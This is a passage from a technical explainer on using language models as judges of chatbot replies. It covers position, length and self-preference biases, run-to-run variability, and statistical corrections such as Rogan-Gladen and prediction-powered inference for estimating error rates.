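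Calling every split verdict a tie can discard useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points on deliberately misleading pairs from LLMBar, in which one reply is clearly better. If those ties counted as wrong, accuracy fell by half the share of split pairs, as in the JudgeBench formula above, so the judges split on roughly 6% to 26% of the pairs. Giving half credit for each tie would remove the loss on average. A better prompt can also prevent splits. With Claude as the judge, ties fell from 33% to 12.5% of verdicts when the prompt included a rubric and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

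When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the replies, a developer comparing two chatbots over many questions can count the split as half a win for each. If a single verdict matters, a split is a good reason to send the pair to a person or a stronger judge. Randomizing the order takes half as many judgments as running both orders, and the bias cancels out over many pairs, but any individual verdict may still depend on the order.

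### Repeated runs

A judge's verdicts can vary from run to run at normal temperatures. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, small numerical differences in the provider's computations can change the verdict.

In an early study, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small judges choose the best of five replies to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. If the runs' errors are independent, it is

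ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ)

where λᵢ is how strongly run i reflects what all the runs have in common, and θᵢ is the run's random error. Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised it for Gemma-1.1-7b and lowered it for Llama-3-8B. The exact values are hard to interpret, because omega is meant for numerical scores and these verdicts were letters with no natural order.

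At temperature 0 omega was always 1, but Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". Suppose a judge picks reply A in 55% of runs at a normal temperature and reply B in 45%. At temperature 0 it may pick A every time, which hides how close the decision was.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three larger judges three times each, with random sampling on. On MT-Bench, alpha between runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the items. The judges in Norman and colleagues' study averaged 0.94 on the same benchmark, probably mainly because they ran at temperature 0, although most were also newer.

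Switching off sampling by setting the temperature to 0 doesn't seem to make verdicts more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges checked whether summaries were faithful to news articles, it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. These drops are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, though the researchers see in them a trade-off between consistency and accuracy. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

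The number of runs needed depends on how close the decision is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict. At temperature 0, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan chose replies of similar quality, so these results probably overstate how unstable verdicts are on ordinary pairs.

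If a share p of runs disagree with the usual verdict, and there are only two possible verdicts, the majority of three runs matches the usual verdict with probability

1 − 3p²(1 − p) − p³

If each run had a 13.6% chance of disagreeing with the usual verdict on every pair, the majority of three runs would match that verdict about 95% of the time. Yagubyan found that reaching 95% took 11 runs, because the instability was concentrated in a few pairs. The median share of disagreeing runs was only 4% to 6%, but the share exceeded 20% for eight of the 29 pairs. For a pair with a 40% chance of disagreement on each run, even the majority of 11 runs matches the usual verdict only about 75% of the time. A developer can save money by running every pair a few times and adding runs only where the first ones disagree.

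Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as incorrect, but the majority can be wrong too, because voting leaves any bias in place.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first reply in 72% of the pairs, but this may not be position bias. The study randomized the order of the replies between runs. If it had recorded verdicts by position, a judge that consistently chose the same reply would have split its verdicts about evenly between first and second, yet GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs. More likely, the study recorded which reply won. In that case, GPT-4o-mini favored reply A in 72% of the pairs, and it had written reply A in every pair.

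Repeated runs also provide a baseline for testing other influences. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a RAND tool that changes a text's layout, wording or length and checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. They tested four judges and concluded that layout changes cause more errors than paraphrasing. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% after paraphrasing, but only 37.5% for exact copies. The layout changes therefore can't explain most of the errors. Each test used only about ten essays, so differences of this size could also be due to chance.

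### Length

A judge may mistake length for thoroughness. According to Norman and colleagues, studies from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to length. Yagubyan cites 2024 research by Stureborg and colleagues that found judges were influenced by length, formatting and bullet points. By contrast, Norman and colleagues' own 2026 results showed a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges.

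These correlations are surprisingly small. Even if length had no influence, chance would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 with this many comparisons, but 17 of the 21 are below 0.005. This may be because the calculation swapped the replies without swapping their lengths, so that a judge's preference for longer replies in one order cancelled its preference in the other. That is only a guess, but the figures are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

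A plain correlation also can't show whether a judge is biased toward length or some longer replies are simply better. Suppose the longer reply is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the better reply will pick the longer one 60 times, which gives a correlation of 0.2 without any bias. Now suppose the longer reply is better in only 40 pairs, and a judge picks it in those 40 and wrongly in ten more. The longer reply wins half the time, so the correlation is zero even though the judge is biased.

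Current judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In simulated patient consultations, where the judges compared whole conversations with the same number of turns, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.7 to 3 places better.

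Ansari and colleagues controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's place in the list, but not for content. Completeness was one of the criteria, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their better ranks. An experiment they cite by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) provides stronger evidence of bias. Some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions, so those answers can't have earned their scores by being more complete.

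Researchers can measure length bias by rewriting replies to be longer or shorter without changing their content, as Dev and colleagues did. It is hard to be sure that nothing else has changed, though, since an added explanation may be useful. The alternative is to measure quality separately and fit a model such as

log-odds that the judge picks A = α × (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (length of A − length of B)

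Here β measures the length bias. The developer can set the length difference to zero to estimate how often each chatbot would win with replies of equal length. This works only if the quality ratings come from a source other than the judge. If the model leaves out quality, β also includes the real advantages of longer replies. Human ratings are an imperfect measure of quality because people may also overrate longer replies.

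### The judge's own writing

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favor their own summaries of news articles, and that this preference correlates with their ability to recognize their own text. The finding suggests that a model shouldn't judge comparisons that include its own replies. But a model's preference for its own replies may be correct if those replies are better.

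Chen and colleagues used math, factual and coding questions with known answers to check when a judge was right to prefer its own reply. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own reply in 55% of math comparisons. When exactly one reply was correct and the judge chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own reply was wrong and the other model's was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong replies, but were more likely to prefer their own reply when it was wrong.

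These results still don't show that the judge favors its own writing. A judge that got a question wrong may not know the answer, and might accept anyone's wrong reply. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing reply with another model's losing reply to the same question. They define self-preference as

(probability of choosing its own losing reply) − (probability of choosing another model's losing reply)

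where the competing reply is the same better one in both cases. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65% on a set of factual questions, and other models' wrong answers about 42%. The difference, 23 points, is the part that depends on who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies this way, including *Beyond the Surface* and the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries of CNN articles a probability of 49%, compared with about 67% for other models' losing summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, so this result depends on another model's judgment. Most of the effect also disappeared in the math and coding results, which don't have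 that weakness.

Judges varied widely around this average. Qwen2.5-72B still had a self-preference of 20 points on math questions, 19 on factual questions and 10 on coding, although the math figure comes from only 20 questions. Many smaller models had none. Results were similar when the comparison included only other models' replies with the same wrong answer, so the remaining preference doesn't come only from the judge repeating its own mistake.

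Ansari and colleagues tested newer models by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. The ranks in the table are calculated from the paper's win rates and rank differences.

| Model | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
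| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The ranks they gave themselves averaged 3.4, but would have averaged 4.5 if all eight had agreed on one ranking, so they can't all be right about their own answers. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their review by physicians, so there is no independent standard to show which judges are wrong.

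The differences aren't a fair way to rank the judges by self-preference. Claude Opus 5's difference could hardly have been larger, since the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. For the two Qwen models, random error could explain part of the difference, because a judge that ranks weak answers partly at random will tend to move them toward the middle. This effect can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges ranked near the middle.

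Scores and ranks can give opposite impressions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. It probably scores all answers strictly, so the scores it gives its own answers need to be compared with those it gives to other models.

Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent self-preference. The judges in the main test saw no names, and revealing them reduced the average difference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges may favor a familiar style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that connect self-preference with how predictable the judge finds a text, and a model's own writing tends to be predictable to it.

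Removing the scoring criteria didn't help in Ansari and colleagues' test either; the average difference was 1.26 places. Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to choose their own wrong replies if they first wrote a long chain of reasoning. Using the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, especially for Qwen models. A judge that didn't write any of the replies is safer, although Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them.

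### The wording of the rubric and the scale

Two prompts that ask for the same judgment can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan gave his two judges a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The wording may not explain all of these changes. The second prompt also asked the judges to work step by step. In addition, each majority came from 20 runs, so a nearly even decision could have changed with the same prompt. Another 20 runs of the original prompt would have shown how often that happens.

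Ansari and colleagues made a larger change by removing their five criteria and asking only for a ranking by overall quality. The judges still put any two answers in the same order 91.5% of the time and chose the same best answer 87% of the time, but the full ranking of eight answers was identical only 16% of the time. Either prompt may therefore work for identifying a clear winner, but the order of closely matched answers depends partly on the prompt, chance, or both.

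The rating scale can also change the verdict. Suppose a judge's impressions of two replies correspond to 4.4 and 4.6. On a scale of whole numbers they become 4 and 5, so a difference of 0.2 looks like a full point. Impressions of 3.6 and 4.4 would both become 4, which hides a larger difference of 0.8.

Judges often use only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their scores varied between runs and clustered near the top. In Yagubyan's study, the replies averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 1.7 points, so a 9 against an 8 is weak evidence of which reply is better.

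A judge's verdicts can conflict when the format changes. *TrustJudge* (2025) found cases in which a judge gave one reply a lower score than another but preferred it in a direct comparison. It also found cycles, in which a judge preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so no ranking of the three replies fits all three verdicts. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner between replies with nearly equal scores, and he takes this as a sign that forced choices exaggerate small differences. The scores may also have been too near the top of the scale to show a difference that the judge could detect.

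Averaging several scores can restore some of the detail lost when a judge gives only whole numbers. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe G-Eval, a method from 2023 that samples 20 scores from the judge and weights them by their probability, so a reply can get a 4.4. This helps only if the judge's scores vary between runs. To test the prompt's effect, a developer can write several versions of the rubric, run each more than once on the same replies, and check whether verdicts differ more between versions than between runs of the same version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats sensitivity to the number of points on the scale as a separate property to test, alongside the effects of order and length.

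## From single verdicts to a claim about a chatbot

Developers usually want to know how often a chatbot's replies are faulty, so they run a judge on thousands of replies and report the share it flags. Judging more replies reduces the random error in that share, but the share still includes false alarms and leaves out faults the judge missed.

### How a judge's mistakes change an error rate

By Collot and colleagues' formula, when a share p of a chatbot's replies are faulty, a judge with recall s and specificity t flags

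q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

The judge in the first worked example, with a recall of 40% and a specificity of 95%, flags 13.75% of the replies when 25% are faulty. With 10,000 replies, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 13.1% to 14.4%, which is narrow but far below the true rate of 25%. The same judge overstates the error rate of a very good chatbot. When 1% of the replies are faulty, it flags 5.35%, most of which are sound.

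Solving for p gives

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models used as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the example, the correction gives 0.0875 / 0.35 = 25%, the true rate. If the judge flags fewer replies than its false alarms alone should produce, the result is negative, and Lee and colleagues set it to zero.

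The correction works only if s and t are right for the chatbot being evaluated. In the earlier comparison, chatbot A had a true error rate of 25% and chatbot B had one of 15%, and the judge's verdicts understated the gap but ranked the two correctly. Now suppose A's errors are subtler, and the judge catches only 20% of them.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 25% | 15% | +10 points |
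| Share flagged, recall 40% for both | 13.75% | 10.25% | +3.5 |
| Share flagged, recall 20% for A | 8.75% | 10.25% | −1.5 |
| The same, corrected with 40% for both | 10.7% | 15% | −4.3 |
| The same, corrected with each chatbot's own recall | 25% | 15% | +10 |

The worse chatbot now looks like the better one, and correcting both with the same recall makes the mistake larger.

A judge's recall can differ between chatbots even if it is equally likely to catch a given type of fault in each. Suppose it catches 60% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones. If 60% of a chatbot's faults are obvious, overall recall is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. If only 20% are obvious, recall falls to 20%. A new version of a chatbot that fixes mainly obvious faults will lower the judge's recall, so the reported percentage reduction in faults will be too large.

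For this reason, developers need to measure recall separately for each chatbot and, where possible, for each kind of fault. Measuring a recall of 40% to within 10 points requires about 92 faulty replies. If a quarter of the replies are faulty, people have to label about 370 to find that many. For a kind of fault that occurs in 1% of replies, they have to label more than 9,000.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges rated it much less accurate. The table shows the results for one judge, Mistral Large. The last two rows use a method described below.

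| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same s and t for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate s and t | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| Prediction-powered, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The judge's J (s + t − 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to chance. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the estimates. Using separate values of s and t for each chatbot avoided the confident wrong answer, but the small J made the interval too wide to use. The prediction-powered estimates put the two chatbots in the right order but gave a lead about three times too large.

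Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before using the same values for both. Even when the check finds no clear difference, the shared correction can still mislead. On math questions, the two models were nearly tied, and neither judge's J clearly differed between them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

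### Correcting a large judged sample with a small human one

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require an estimate of recall or specificity. The judge grades a large sample of N replies, and both people and the judge grade a smaller random sample of n replies from the same chatbot. The estimated error rate is

p = h + λ(q_N − q_n)

where h is the share that people found faulty in the small sample, q_n is the share the judge flagged there, and q_N is the share it flagged in the large sample. In the original version, λ is 1.

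Suppose people find faults in 26% of 400 replies. The judge flags 14% of the same replies and 13.75% of another 10,000. The estimated fault rate is 26% + (13.75% − 14%) = 25.75%. The judge misses many faults in both samples, so the misses cancel in the subtraction. Its verdicts serve only to adjust for the small sample, which probably contained slightly more faults than usual.

A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate least variable. For a weak judge λ is close to 0, and the result is close to the human labels alone. With the best λ, the variance is

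(p(1 − p) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

A Rogan-Gladen interval also has to include the uncertainty from the small sample. Lee and colleagues use the variance

(q(1 − q) / N + p²s(1 − s) / n_f + (1 − p)²t(1 − t) / n_s) / (s + t − 1)²

where n_f and n_s are the numbers of faulty and sound replies with human labels. They also make small adjustments for small samples. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more replies, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. In the example, leaving those two out would give a margin of 1.9 points instead of 8.9.

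The next table compares the methods for the same judge, a true error rate of 25%, 10,000 judged replies and 400 human labels.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±3.8 |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is much less precise than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal and the supply of judged replies is unlimited, both must be at least 85% when half the replies are faulty, and about 88% when a quarter are. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

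In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples, even the original prediction-powered method is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The small sample was people's labels for 10% of the votes, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. For some combinations of judge and models, intervals from the raw verdicts missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

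Those PPI++ intervals are no narrower than human labels alone would give. Each small sample had between 41 and 49 votes, for which the usual formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for a different reason. Prediction-powered inference needs a labeled sample representative of the replies being evaluated. If a developer reuses labels from an older version of the chatbot that had more faults, the estimate will be wrong even if the judge's recall and specificity haven't changed. Rogan-Gladen allows the share of faults to differ between the labeled sample and the replies being evaluated. It also lets the developer label extra faulty replies or extra sound ones, whichever would narrow the interval most. But it still fails if the new faults are harder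 for the judge to detect, as with chatbot A.

For a comparison, it is therefore safer to label a fresh random sample of responses from each chatbot. With 400 human labels per chatbot, prediction-powered inference would estimate the gap between A and B to within 5.2 points, even though the judge's recall is 20% for one and 40% for the other. Human labels alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so adding the judge reduces the margin by only 0.3 points.

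Neither correction removes mistakes in the human labels. If both the human labelers and the judge miss a contradiction, the corrected rate will not include it.

### How many labels a judge can save

The variance formula also shows how much a judge is worth. When the supply of judged replies is unlimited, n human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as precise as

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.19, so 100 labels do the work of 124.

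Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels. The result assumes that the judge is right on at least 50% of replies, and that this share is no higher than the share of the model's replies that are good.

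Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are faulty and the judge is wrong about 10% of the replies. The value of the judge's verdicts then depends on which mistakes it makes.

| The judge's mistakes | Recall | Specificity | Share flagged | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All missed faults | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Half missed faults, half false alarms | 50% | 94% | 10% | 125 |
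| All false alarms | 100% | 89% | 20% | 180 |

Even the judge that catches every fault is wrong in half of its flags, because it flags as many good replies as faulty ones. Raw agreement is also a poor guide to an error rate. All three judges in the table agree with the truth on 90% of replies, but their flags give error rates of 0%, 10% and 20%.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each reply is either good or bad, and people label a random sample.
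- The estimate has no systematic bias.
- The method uses only the verdicts and labels, without modeling which messages are harder.
- Judging a reply is about as hard as writing a good one. This is what makes the comparison between the judge's accuracy and the model's meaningful.

A judge can save more labels when judging a response is easier than producing one. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, it could save up to three-quarters of the labels. That could happen when the judge can run the code it is grading or has a reference answer.

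Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. The savings were larger when Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but the factor still stayed below two when the model it graded was stronger.

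Later studies have mostly looked for better ways to use the human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made each human label worth about 1.5 labels in its simulations. Many conversational judges fall short of that. In the earlier table from *MEDAL*, the highest correlation with people's overall scores was 0.48, which gives a ρ² of 0.23 and would make each human label worth about 1.3 labels.

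A judge can save even less labeling when a developer compares two versions of the same system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that both versions succeed and fail on largely the same tasks, so there are few differences for the judge to detect. Suppose a judge has a ρ² of 0.5 for each version separately, and the versions' results have a correlation of 0.8. If the judge's errors on the two versions are unrelated, ρ² for the difference between them falls to 0.17, and 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give only as much precision as 120 labels alone. The loss is smaller if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, because those mistakes cancel.

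Other studies change which replies people label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organized by the judge's scores, for instance by grouping replies by score and having people label some from each group. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the votes so far to choose which pairs of models people should compare next. Both methods drop the simple random sampling that Dorner and colleagues' proof assumes, so the proof's limit doesn't apply to them directly. But Dorner and colleagues had already tested sampling by group and found that judges rarely more than doubled the value of human labels with that method either.

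### Panels of judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues proposed using a panel of different models instead of one judge. Norman and colleagues cite the proposal as a way to reduce costs. A panel should also reduce the effect of any one model's peculiarities, such as a preference for its own replies.

Majority voting can't fix low recall, even if the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose three such judges each have a recall of 40% and a specificity of 95%. If at least two must flag a reply for it to count as faulty, recall falls to 35% and specificity rises to 99%. If one flag is enough, recall rises to 78% but specificity falls to 86%, so people may have to review many more false alarms.

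Real judges share many mistakes, so their panels gain less than this. In Kohli's test, nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and Kohli notes that no way of weighting the votes could raise that to three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested panels on seven sets of graded replies, using the median score as the verdict. No panel clearly beat the best single judge on any set. The study also examined 83 cases in which the decision model Jev was confident but wrong according to the labels. The median of three stronger language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of those labels may be faulty, but a panel wouldn't reveal that either.

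The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to panels, because that judge was chosen for its accuracy on the same replies. A developer without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. But a panel has its own recall and specificity, and its error rate needs the same correction as a single judge's.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

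Another option is to have people review the replies the judge is least certain about. Dang and colleagues tested this on 300 questions and answers from Vietnamese news articles, with three people labeling each of the chatbot's answers. Their judge calculates its confidence in a verdict by multiplying the confidence of its reasoning steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, up to five steps and a confidence threshold of 0.4, people reviewed less than 30% of the answers and caught over 90% of the judge's mistakes. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, they reviewed about 45% and caught about 60%, which isn't much better than picking answers at random.

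The first result looks better than it is, because the multi-step method also made more mistakes than a simple prompt that asked only for a label. Its accuracy with GPT-4o-mini is available only for up to three steps, where it mislabeled about 56 of the 300 answers, compared with about 24 for the simple prompt. If the five-step version made a similar number of mistakes, catching 90% of them would leave about six. Reviewing up to 90 answers would therefore leave about 18 fewer mistakes than using the simple prompt without review. Dang and colleagues also set the threshold by hand, so a developer would need a separate labeled sample to choose one for another chatbot.

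Referral corrects mistakes that the judge is unsure about, but not those it is confident about, such as Jev's. Dorner and colleagues also warn that leaving out the cases where a judge abstains distorts a comparison between models if the judge abstains more often on some models' replies than on others'. The average for a chatbot with many subtle faults could then exclude its worst replies.

Using human labels for the uncertain cases avoids this problem, but the judge's confident verdicts still need checking. Suppose a judge is uncertain about 30% of the replies, and people find faults in 40% of those. They also label a random sample of the remaining 70% and find faults in 10% of the sample. The estimated share of all replies with faults is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. Without the random sample, the developer would have to rely on the judge's verdicts for 70% of the replies.

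### A five-step check before using a judge

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for developers to run before they use a judge. Each step deals with a specific problem.

| Step | What it detects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Report kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure | Agreement that chance could produce | Whether the judge misses faults or raises false alarms |
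| Run each pair in both orders and report position bias | A preference for the first or second reply | Changes in both directions that cancel out |
| Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored answers switched off | Verdicts that change between runs | Close decisions that temperature 0 hides, and mistakes the judge repeats |
| Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers | A judge that does well on only one kind of task | Performance on the developer's own chatbot |
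| If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | A judge that is consistent but biased | Every other consistent bias, such as one toward length |

The steps take little work because the benchmarks already have labels. The fifth step adds little, since the second already measures position bias, and a large bias is a problem whether or not the judge is consistent. The second and fifth also apply only to pairwise comparison. A developer who scores single replies could instead check how the scores change with the wording of the prompt, which Norman and colleagues didn't vary.

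No step measures recall on the chatbot that the developer wants to evaluate. A judge could pass all five steps and still rank chatbot A above chatbot B. To address this gap, Fiedler's guidelines recommend reporting recall, specificity and J for each model, all with confidence intervals, and stating whether the models shared one labeled sample. When J is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favorable result.

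Developers also have to repeat the checks, because providers sometimes update their models without notice. When only the judge changes, developers can rerun it on replies that people have already labeled. A new version of the chatbot writes new replies, so people have to label a fresh sample.
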